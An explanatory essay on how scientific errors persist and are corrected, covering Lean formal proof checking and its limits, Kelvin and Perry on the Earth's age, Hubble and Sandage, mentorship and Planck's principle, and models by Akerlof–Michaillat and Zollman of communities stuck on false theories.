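From the 1890s Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi led the study of algebraic surfaces, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. They knew these surfaces better than anyone else, and most of what they claimed was right. But they often argued from how a typical surface behaves, or assumed that whatever holds while a surface gradually changes still holds at the limit, without saying exactly when such arguments are valid. They can fail. For example, the equation x² + y² = r² describes a circle for every positive r, but a single point at r = 0.

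Enriques and Severi each published a proof of an important theorem about surfaces in 1904 and 1905. Both proofs were faulty, and the two men were still quarrelling decades later about how to repair them. Henri Poincaré showed in 1910, by quite different methods, that the theorem was true, but some later claims were false. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes (points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone), but in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

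A reader trained in the same school as a proof's author could fill the gaps in the proof with the same mistaken intuition, and so accept it. Graders who have never met can likewise share an error if they all learned from the same misleading textbook. An outsider might distrust the proof but could not easily identify the wrong step.

Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, was writing a book on the Italian school's results in the 1930s when he found that he could not complete some of the proofs. He then spent years rebuilding the subject on abstract algebra. André Weil wanted to do geometry over finite number systems, where nothing changes gradually and pictures are little help, and he published new foundations in 1946. Geometers could now state exactly what a theorem claimed, so a counterexample could refute it. Many of the old results held up, including most of Enriques's classification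 of surfaces, but others had to prove them again.

### Why Voevodsky turned to a computer

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, made mistakes in two of his own proofs. He found one around 1999, in the proof of a key lemma, while lecturing on a paper he had published in 1993. Other mathematicians had studied the paper and built on it without noticing the mistake. The lemma could not be repaired, but a weaker one was enough for its uses.

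The other case took longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to a result that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published around 1990. Simpson could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so the mistake could have been in his counterexample. Voevodsky believed the proof was correct until 2013. He later wrote that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be right.

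He responded by using a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The best known today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. A user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in code. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and its kernel, a small part of the program, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already accepted.

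For example, a user might want to prove in Lean that the square of an even number is even. A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k, so the user has to supply a whole number whose double is n². If the user supplies 2k², Lean's kernel can confirm from the rules of arithmetic that (2k)² = 2 × 2k². If the user supplies k², Lean rejects the proof.

If Grunwald had written his lemma in Lean, it would have failed in the same way. Any step that works only for odd primes would have required a proof that p is odd, which nobody can give for an arbitrary prime. Lean would have shown the case p = 2 as unproved, whatever Grunwald or his readers expected.

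Until recently, formalization was too slow for most mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Hales had first proved the conjecture in 1998, but after years of trying to check the proof, the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. AI made formalization far faster in 2026, when Anthropic's system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines.

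AI formalization can also find mistakes that AI reviewers miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several AI reviews of a draft missed gaps in its arguments for two cases. An OpenAI model found the gaps within about a day of starting to formalize the paper in Lean. Formalization exposes gaps that a human or AI reviewer can overlook, because Lean's kernel cannot accept a proof until they are filled.

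### An error in a standard reference

In 2006 four physicists published a theorem about a popular extension of particle physics with two Higgs fields instead of one. The theory is stable only if its potential energy can't fall without limit, and they gave a simple test for this. Their paper became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to formalize it because the task looked easy and an error unlikely, but found that the main theorem was false.

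The fields can point in many directions and have any size s. Their energy is As + Bs², where A and B depend on the direction. The 2006 test requires that in every direction either B is positive, or B is zero and A is not negative. This guarantees a lowest energy in each direction, which is −A²/(4B) when A is negative and B is positive. But this lowest energy can fall without limit as the direction changes. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, a family of directions labelled by an angle θ has A = −sin θ and B = (1 − cos θ)².

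| θ (radians) | A | B | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.479 | 0.0150 | −3.8 |
| 0.1 | −0.0998 | 0.0000250 | −99.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.0100 | 0.0000000025 | −10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theory is unstable even though every direction passes the test. The physicists had in effect confused "every direction has a lowest energy" with "there is a lowest energy for all directions". The two statements sound alike in English, but Lean does not accept a proof of one as a proof of the other.

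Tooby-Smith found no sign in the literature that anyone had noticed the error in twenty years. It may have gone unnoticed partly because it affects only theories on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler criterion that it does not affect. Tooby-Smith worries that many physics papers contain such errors, because this paper was one of the first that anyone had tried to formalize. We can't tell from one case how many do, but this case is stronger evidence than a single case usually is because Tooby-Smith was not looking for a mistake.

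Formalising mathematical papers has also exposed errors. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, reports many errors and omissions in the written proof of a published result, all of which could be repaired. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports that its system, when run on one of the team's own papers, refuted two minor results that could not be repaired.

### What Lean cannot check

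Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The slip is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is worse, because Lean will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

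Even specialists often get formal statements wrong. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) hand-wrote formal statements of the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal and reviewed each one. An AI audit then found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In another seven cases, it found that the theorem was false as printed because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one such as that a set is not empty. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which classifies such mistakes, includes statements that changed as later papers repeated them, usually through typing errors. Even a perfect proof checker can't detect these inherited errors.

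The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel was missing a check. An older version of a second, separately written checker also accepted the proof, because of a different bug. A third checker had the same bug as Lean because its programmer had copied that part of Lean's design. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. Running two checkers is still a good precaution, since a false proof has to get past both, but the second adds little if its design was copied from the first.

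DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to relying on mechanical checking at all. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it. They think AI now produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, and some of those proofs overturned common assumptions in 2026. They are right that a checked proof nobody understands teaches mathematicians little. However, the social process has a mixed record of catching errors. Grunwald's theorem received the kind of scrutiny they recommend. Its error went unnoticed when Whaples simplified the theorem and nearly went unnoticed when Artin's students discussed it in a seminar, though that seminar also brought the proof to Wang's attention.

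Lean may also accept a formal proof when the written proof is wrong, because an AI can change the argument while translating it (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026, *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*).

These problems matter more as AI formalizes the existing literature. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a collection of papers that its model Gemini 4 had translated into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) puts the total at 27,939. A key result was marked as refuted in 1,109 of them, or about 4%, according to *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Some of these will be real errors, but others will be mistranslations or conventions that every specialist knows. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* leaves it to people to find out which.

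When a paper depends on a known result that nobody has formalized yet, the project adds that result as an axiom and records the addition. In 1940 an obvious candidate would have been Grunwald's theorem, which was later shown to be false, and Lean would have accepted any valid deduction from it.

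## Who corrects the error: pupils, outsiders or the next generation?

Shianghao Wang disproved Grunwald's theorem days after a student had presented a proof of it in Artin's seminar. A pupil often knows a teacher's methods well enough to find the flaw in them, but may owe the teacher a career. An outsider has less to lose but may not understand the argument.

### Kelvin's assistant

In the late nineteenth century the most famous estimate of the Earth's age came from the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) explains how he reached it. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot ball and had been losing heat by conduction through solid rock ever since. The outside cools first, and as the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises more gradually with depth. People had measured this rise underground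 in several parts of the world, so Kelvin could use it to estimate the Earth's age.

Call the initial temperature T, the time since cooling began t, and the temperature gradient near the surface G. The thermal diffusivity k measures how quickly heat spreads through the rock. Conduction then gives:

- G = T / √(πkt), so t = T² / (πkG²)

With an initial temperature of 3,900°C, a diffusivity of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second and a gradient of 0.0365°C per metre:

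- t = 3,900² / (3.14 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0365²) ≈ 3.03 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 96 million years

The estimated age varies with the inverse square of the gradient, so doubling the gradient would cut the age to 24 million years and halving it would raise the age to 384 million. Kelvin allowed for this by giving a range of 24 to 400 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Better measurements would not have helped him, because his method gives at most 96 million years even with modern values.

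Kelvin had also calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years, since he knew of no source for its energy except gravity. England and colleagues think he became more confident in his age for the Earth because it agreed with this limit. The two calculations were independent, but their agreement was a weak check, because an upper limit agrees with every age below it. Both were wrong, for different reasons. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about, whereas a physicist of the time could find the mistake about the Earth.

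John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's in Glasgow, found the error in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age in 1894. Perry thought it "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", so he examined the assumptions instead. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves as slowly through the deep Earth as through the rock at the surface. If the interior is at least partly fluid, it circulates and keeps carrying heat up to the base of a thin solid lid. The cooled layer then stops thickening, and the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep for far longer.

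A rough calculation with the same numbers shows how much longer. Suppose the lid is 50 kilometres thick (L) and everything beneath it is well mixed. At first the gradient is 3,900 / 50 = 78°C per kilometre, and it falls only as the whole interior cools. If the interior stores as much heat per cubic metre as the lid does, and R is the Earth's radius of 6,370 kilometres, the time it takes for the gradient to fall to 36.5°C per kilometre is:

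- t = (LR / 3k) × ln(T / LG) = 2.8 billion years × ln(78 / 36.5) ≈ 2.1 billion years

England and colleagues put the limit for such a lid at 2 to 3 billion years. Perry also modelled a solid interior that conducts heat much better than surface rock, and again found that the Earth could be several billion years old.

Perry first tried to persuade Kelvin in private, because he revered Kelvin and did not want to embarrass him, but Kelvin dismissed his argument. Perry then published in *Nature* in 1895, so unlike Grete Hermann he did not lack readers. Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the Earth were as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock could be rigid for a day and still flow over a billion years, and he alluded to one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which bullets sank through a layer of shoemaker's wax over several months. Rock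 is not like wax, he wrote, "but 10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great!" A stranger would have been unlikely to think of the wax, but Kelvin still missed the point.

Other readers accepted Perry's conclusion without taking up his argument. Biologists wanted more time for evolution and welcomed the result, though they admitted they couldn't follow his argument. Geologists took the result as proof that their own judgement was better than simple physics. Perry did not press the matter and returned to his other interests.

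In 1904, with Kelvin in the audience, Ernest Rutherford said that radioactivity was a new source of heat and removed Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age. This became the usual explanation of Kelvin's mistake, but it is wrong. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only about the outer 100 kilometres of the Earth, which is about 5% of the mantle, so adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes the answer. Geologists eventually found the right age by using radioactivity to date rocks. But they had rejected Kelvin's figure for a bad reason, which most geologists still believed in 2007, according to England and colleagues. They also missed an implication of Perry's argument, that apparently solid rock can flow. Opponents of continental drift denied this until the 1960s.

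### Hubble's heir

Allan Sandage had an easier time correcting the astronomer he had worked for, partly because Edwin Hubble was dead by then.

In 1929 Hubble published evidence that more distant galaxies move away from us faster. The ratio of speed to distance, called the Hubble constant, gives a rough age for the universe. If a galaxy has always moved at its present speed, dividing its distance by that speed gives the time since everything was close together. Hubble's value was about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years), which implies an age of about 2 billion years. By the 1940s geologists had dated the Earth to around 3 billion years. The physicists' age was too short, and the geologists had better evidence against it than they had had against Kelvin's.

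Hubble's speeds for galaxies were good, but his distances were far too small. For nearby galaxies he relied on Cepheids, stars that brighten and fade regularly. The slower a Cepheid's cycle, the more light it gives off, so an astronomer can infer its true brightness from its cycle, then work out its distance by comparing that with how bright it looks. Hubble took the scale for converting cycle length to true brightness from Harlow Shapley, who had unknowingly combined two different kinds of star in it.

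Walter Baade, a colleague of Hubble's at the Mount Wilson Observatory, corrected Hubble's distance to the Andromeda galaxy. During the Second World War, he used the blackout in nearby Los Angeles to photograph individual stars at the center of Andromeda, and recognized two populations of stars. He later searched the galaxy with the new 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain for a fainter type of variable star, which should have been just visible at Hubble's distance, but he didn't find any. In 1952 Baade concluded that Hubble's Cepheids were about four times as luminous as astronomers had thought. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so Andromeda had to be about twice as far away. At the meeting where Baade announced this, astronomers from Pretoria reported the same kind of faint variable in the Magellanic Clouds, two smaller galaxies, at about the brightness that Baade's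 new scale required.

Sandage wrote his doctoral thesis under Baade while working as Hubble's observing assistant, and took over Hubble's programme when Hubble died in 1953. In 1958 he reported that Hubble had made another mistake, taking glowing clouds of hydrogen in more distant galaxies for the brightest single stars. The clouds give off more light than any star, so these galaxies were also farther away than Hubble had calculated.

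| Year | Astronomers | Hubble constant | Age implied by constant speeds (billions of years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Hubble | about 500 | 2 |
| 1952 | Baade | about 250 | 4 |
| 1956 | Humason, Mayall and Sandage | 180 | 5 |
| 1958 | Sandage | 75 | 13 |
| 1975 | Sandage and Tammann | about 55 | 18 |
| 2001 | Hubble Space Telescope team | 72 | 14 |

Sandage's 1958 figure agrees well with modern ones, but he and Gustav Tammann lowered it to about 55 in the 1970s. They defended low values for decades against Gérard de Vaucouleurs, who argued for about 100. Later measurements fell in between, so the pupil who had removed most of Hubble's error went on to defend a smaller error of his own.

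Sandage had advantages that Perry lacked. He had Hubble's programme and time on the largest telescope in the world, and anyone could see on a better photograph that a blurred patch was a cloud, without following a difficult argument. Astronomers also had an obvious reason to want the distances corrected, since the universe cannot be younger than the Earth.

### Leaving the teacher's subject

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Because talented students tend to find distinguished mentors, the study compared protégés whose mentors had similar records. Protégés were more successful if they worked on topics unlike their mentor's, and less successful if they wrote a large share of their papers with their mentor. Going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowered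 the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which divides the odds by about 4.5. If a protégé with no joint papers had a 10% chance of a prize, one with only joint papers would have about a 2.4% chance.

In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied more than 500,000 mentor-pupil pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They found that pupils gained the most citations when they worked at a moderate distance from their mentor's topics, and fewer when they stayed very close or went very far. The most successful pupils often began in one of their mentor's sidelines. In chemistry, about 39% of pupils earned more citations than their mentor in the mentor's sidelines, but only about 3% did so in the mentor's main topics.

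These are measures of success, which may have little to do with correcting anyone's errors. A student who doubted that humans have 48 chromosomes but kept quiet and moved to maize genetics would count as highly independent, yet the error would remain. Perry, by contrast, went back to his old employer's subject, where he had nothing to gain. Xing and colleagues also could not count people who became independent early and then left science, so their figures may make independence look safer than it is.

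*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* examined postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine and found that they were more likely to get an independent post if their two successive mentors had published on dissimilar topics. Having two dissimilar mentors may also help a researcher notice when one of them is wrong, though the study did not test this. But among those who got a post, the ones whose research resembled their graduate mentor's went on to train more researchers themselves. If this holds generally, beliefs close to the teacher's reach more pupils in the next generation than beliefs that depart from them, regardless of which are true.

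### Do the opponents have to die?

Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins when the people who oppose it die and younger scientists, who have known it from the start, take their place. The claim that opponents die rather than change their minds is known as Planck's principle.

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested one consequence of the principle, that younger scientists should have accepted Darwin's theory of evolution more readily than older ones. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, to 1869. Younger scientists were somewhat readier to accept evolution, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation, so the journal's report that age had no influence is slightly too strong. The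 journal also mentions a study of plate tectonics in which older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones.

The speed of many corrections is also evidence against Planck's view that new ideas win because their opponents die. If scientific careers last about 40 years and retirements are spread evenly, a field replaces about 2.5% of its members a year. Cytologists, including Hsu, accepted within a year or so that humans have 46 chromosomes. Physicists corrected the electron's charge within about three years, by which time perhaps one in thirteen of them would have been new.

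Planck was thinking of revolutions, though, which are rare and hard to ignore. A powerful scientist may find it easier to delay a correction in a small dispute within an established theory.

### When an eminent scientist dies early

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this in the life sciences by studying 452 eminent researchers who died while still active. Half of them had died by the age of 61. The details here are from their working paper, issued in 2015 and revised in 2018.

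A subfield can grow or shrink for many reasons besides a death, so the study used a comparison group. It matched each paper from a dead scientist's laboratory with papers of the same year and journal from the laboratories of eminent scientists who were still alive. The matching also took into account the scientist's age, the number of authors and the number of citations. For example, one match for a yeast paper by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was a hepatitis C paper from Alan Perelson's group. A program then collected other papers on the same subject as each paper by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. This gave 3,076 small subfields that had lost a leading figure and 31,142 that had not. The two groups had developed similarly up to the year of the death.

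After the scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise was only relative, because activity was declining in both sets of subfields. If outsiders' papers fell from 100 to 80 a year in a comparison subfield, they would fall from 100 to about 87 in a subfield that had lost its star. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the two changes combine to a relative rise of about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change.

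The extra papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but cited newer literature and seldom cited the dead scientist's work. The effect was largest among papers that later became highly cited. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so other subfields lost some of the work that these subfields gained.

The stars probably did not deliberately keep outsiders out, since only three of the 452 stars had sat on a panel awarding grants from the US National Institutes of Health in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. The increase was concentrated in the subfields of the most distinguished scientists, which suggests that outsiders saw little point in competing with them. It also seemed smaller where the remaining researchers formed a tight group, or where the star's collaborators sat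 on grant panels or held much of the funding, though most of these differences are too uncertain to rely on.

Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for those who died old. This fits poorly with Planck's view, because if ageing opponents were the obstacle, the deaths of older scientists should have had the larger effect. A scientist's standing seems to matter more than age, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which examines the rise of deep learning, interprets the evidence the same way.

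None of this shows that the newcomers corrected anything. Azoulay and colleagues say that the new papers need not contradict what a subfield believed, and a citation measure they tried suggested no radical break. Many citations also don't mean that a paper is right. In the muscle-disease literature that Greenberg traced, ranking papers by citations would have put those supporting the β amyloid claim far above those that counted against it.

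### Do young scientists overturn more?

In May 2026, *Science* published the largest recent study of age and new ideas, by Cui and colleagues. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, they analysed the careers of 12.5 million scientists and found that scientists write fewer "disruptive" papers as they age, and more papers that combine existing ideas in new ways. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) similarly finds that teams with a larger share of first-time authors write more disruptive papers.

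Both rely on what researchers call the disruption index. Take a paper and sort the later literature into three groups: i papers cite it but none of the works it cites, j papers cite it together with some of those works, and k papers cite only those works. The index is:

- D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A score near 1 means that later authors cite the new paper but not the work that came before it. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that new ideas have replaced established ones.

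Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index shows only a change in what people cite. If only three papers cite an article, and just one of them also cites the article's references, the article scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, although nobody would call it a breakthrough. Larrègue and Gingras also added country names that Cui and colleagues had left off a graph. The countries that ranked as most disruptive were Iraq and Nigeria, where 57.5% and 56% of papers had a positive score, against 26.9% in China. Scientists in all three countries had almost the same average career age, so age can't explain the gap. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) splits the index into parts and similarly suggests that earlier findings about age may mostly reflect something other than the ability to produce paradigm-shifting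 work.

The index is misleading for corrections. Suppose Jones corrects Smith's count of 48 chromosomes to 46 and cites Smith's paper. Any later paper that recounts the correction and cites both of them counts as a j paper, which lowers the score of Jones's correction. Hermann's refutation would have scored about zero for thirty years, because physicists kept citing von Neumann and hardly anybody cited her.

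Other findings from Cui and colleagues don't depend on the index. For each year that scientists age, the average paper they cite gets about a month older. The paper they cite most over their career typically came out two years before their own first publication, around when they were students. They also seem to pass the habit on, since the study found that older researchers push younger colleagues towards older references, including when reviewing those colleagues' papers. This is good evidence that scientists hold on to what they learned in training. It doesn't show whether what they learned was wrong, and in most cases it presumably wasn't.

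Some evidence suggests that the attachment has more to do with staying in one field than with age. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) finds that scientists who keep moving between fields produce innovative work throughout their careers, while those who specialize become less innovative. However, people who move may be more adventurous to begin with.

Young researchers may also do better with an older ally than alone. In a study of 20 million biomedical articles, *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) found that younger scientists were more likely to build on new ideas, and that a young first author with a more experienced last author was an especially good combination. The older partner may also help a new idea spread, which matters because a correction usually has to reach people its author has never met. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* reports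 that researchers close to an innovator in the network of biomedical science take up young innovators' ideas most, while those farther away take up mid-career innovators' ideas most.

To test directly who corrects errors, researchers would list known errors and record who found each one, how old they were and who had taught them. They would also have to include people who found an error but were ignored, and such people are hard to trace. A list made before 1924, for example, would have missed Ibn al-Nafis.

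Cui and colleagues argue that the end of compulsory retirement for professors in the United States in 1994 caused American scientists to cite older work than British scientists did. Larrègue and Gingras checked a longer period and found that references had been getting older in both countries since well before 1994. In one of their two databases, the average age of references from 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain.

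Even if retirement did speed up the arrival of new people, it would remove an error only if they believed something else. Belief in a ten-to-one ratio of glial cells to neurons outlasted most careers because students learned it from textbooks before their teachers retired. A field can also replace all its members and keep the error if senior scientists promote the juniors who agree with them, as they do in a model by the economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat.

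## When does a community of researchers get stuck on a false theory?

In *Beetles* (2017), Akerlof and Michaillat based their model of science on an experiment with flour beetles. In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species into jars of flour, expecting the species better suited to the jar to take over. One species always died out, but not always the same one. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so a species that got ahead tended to get further ahead.

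*Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) describes two competing groups of scientists. One group holds a better theory than the other, but nobody knows which. Senior scientists never change their minds, and their students adopt their theories. When a student applies for tenure, a permanent academic post, a randomly chosen senior scientist decides the case. Successful candidates train their own students, and the others leave.

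The better theory tends to produce better research, so judges who looked only at the research would deny promotion to the theory's supporters less often. Akerlof and Michaillat define a field's power as the chance that such an unbiased judge denies promotion to a candidate who holds the worse theory. The term comes from statistics, where it means the chance that a test rejects a false hypothesis. Power is low if the evidence is poor, or if senior scientists don't use the evidence when they decide whom to promote.

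The senior scientists in the model also slightly favour candidates who share their theory. An unbiased senior scientist would reject a candidate who holds the better theory with probability α, and accept one who holds the worse theory with probability β (1 minus the power). With a bias of ε = 0.2, senior scientists who hold the better theory make each error a fifth less often, and those who hold the worse theory make each a fifth more often.

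### The condition for the better theory to win

If a share σ of the senior scientists hold the better theory, the bias multiplies both mistakes by the same average factor:

- σ(1 − ε) + (1 − σ)(1 + ε) = 1 + ε − 2εσ

The chances of getting tenure are then:

- with the better theory: 1 − α(1 + ε − 2εσ)
- with the worse theory: β(1 + ε − 2εσ)

Both groups train students and retire at the same rates, so the better theory gains ground whenever its candidates have the higher chance:

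- (α + β)(1 + ε − 2εσ) < 1

This is hardest to satisfy when almost nobody holds the better theory and σ is close to 0. If the better theory can grow even then, it always wins. Setting σ to 0 and replacing β with 1 − power gives the condition for that:

- power ≥ α + ε / (1 + ε)

If unbiased judges would refuse 30% of the candidates who hold the better theory, and the bias is 0.2, the field needs a power of at least 0.3 + 0.2/1.2, or about 47%. The table compares fields with powers of 50% and 35%.

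| Senior scientists who hold the better theory | Chance of tenure with the better theory | With the worse theory, power 50% | With the worse theory, power 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 58% | 75% |
| 30% | 68% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 65% |

When power is 50%, the better theory's candidates do better in every row, and the theory takes over from any starting point. When power is 35%, they do worse until about 37% of the senior scientists hold the better theory. If the theory starts below that share, it dies out, even though the evidence still favours it and its opponents are no more biased than its supporters.

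The economist Milton Friedman argued that a lack of experiments only slows the removal of false theories. In the model, this is true if nobody is biased. With a power of 35%, holders of the better theory would then get tenure 70% of the time and the others 65%, and this small advantage would eventually eliminate the worse theory. But with a bias of just over 5%, the worse theory can survive. The earlier working paper adds that only the bias of the worse theory's supporters affects whether that theory can survive, because a new theory has too few supporters for their bias to matter.

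Higher statistical power can reverse the decline of a better theory. If 10% of a field's senior scientists hold that theory, raising power from 35% to above 44% would make their share grow again.

The model's weakest assumption is that senior scientists never change their minds. If each of them trained one candidate every five years, the better theory would need about 31 years to spread from 10% to 90% of senior scientists, even if nobody were biased and no holder of the worse theory ever got tenure. Cytologists corrected the human chromosome number in about one year, so promotion can't have been the main cause of that change. The model is better suited to disputes in which people have committed their careers to one side.

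### Do the historical examples fit?

Akerlof and Michaillat support their model with historical cases. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth circles the Sun, but few astronomers accepted it for nearly a century. They could fit awkward observations into Ptolemy's Earth-centred system by adding epicycles, small circles along which the planets moved. From 1609 Galileo's telescopes revealed moons around Jupiter and phases of Venus, which were much harder to reconcile with Ptolemy's system. Belief in the moving Earth then spread quickly.

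The timing fits the model, since a rise in power came before the change. But a quick spread suggests that astronomers changed their minds, which the model rules out. Astronomers were also choosing among more than two theories. The phases of Venus refute Ptolemy's system but fit Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth.

The second case is bloodletting. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of the illness with similar patients bled later, and found that the death rate was 76% higher in the first group. This was evidence against early bleeding, but he had no comparison group of patients who weren't bled at all. In the 1860s John Hughes Bennett of Edinburgh reported no deaths among 105 patients he had treated without bloodletting. When bloodletting was the standard treatment, more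 than a third of patients had died, though they came from earlier years and may have differed in other ways. William Osler's leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for robust patients in 1909, and later editions did so until 1942.

Doctors had some evidence here, but it hardly affected who became a doctor. The historian John Harley Warner read doctors' letters and found that they refused to give up treatments they had seen work "on account of somebody else's numbers". Akerlof and Michaillat also count a field that ignores its evidence as having low power. Such a broad definition makes their model hard to refute, because one can explain any long-lived error by saying that the field ignored the evidence. The letters Warner read independently show that doctors did ignore it.

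The case that fits the model best is radical mastectomy, a breast cancer operation that removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue. American surgeons adopted it in the 1890s. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics in which patients survived just as well after much smaller operations, yet in 1968 radical mastectomy still made up 86% of breast cancer surgery. Surgeons fiercely opposed a randomized trial, whose results confirmed Crile's in 1981. Senior surgeons admitted trainees to the profession for performing the operation well, so a trainee who doubted it had little chance to rise, which is close to the mechanism in the model.

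A fourth case, from economics, falls outside the model because the model begins only once a theory's first supporters are training students, and Uriel Crocker had no students for anyone to turn down. In 1887 Crocker, a Boston lawyer, argued that an economy can produce more than people are able and willing to buy. Economists dismissed the idea until the Great Depression. When Michaillat later summarized the model in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, Crocker's article had three citations on Google Scholar, one of them from Akerlof and Michaillat.

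Akerlof and Michaillat did not measure power or bias in these cases, and they chose cases in which a better theory had been slow to gain acceptance. The examples show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it operates.

### Sharing results too widely

A community can also get stuck without any favouritism, even if its members share all their findings and reason perfectly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this can happen, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

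Four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think the new one is probably better, so only they try it. Each gets a disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

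By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher started with odds of 0.66/0.34 = 1.94:

- after both results: 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86, a probability of 0.46
- after one result: 1.94 × 2/3 = 1.29, a probability of 0.56

If all four share their results, even the optimist's confidence in the new treatment drops below one half, and everyone uses the old one. Using the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the optimist had not heard about the other researcher's result, at least one person would have kept testing the new treatment.

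Zollman simulated this with larger groups:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
2. Those above one half use the new treatment on a batch of patients. The others use the old one.
3. Everyone updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.
4. The steps repeat until everyone has returned to the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

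He compared a ring, where each researcher hears from two neighbours, with a complete network, where everybody hears from everybody. Researchers in the ring were slower but more often right. He then tested every possible network of up to six people, and those with fewer links again tended to be more reliable. When only one person was still trying the new treatment, a highly connected network was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few people, and the rest keep collecting evidence that may later change their minds.

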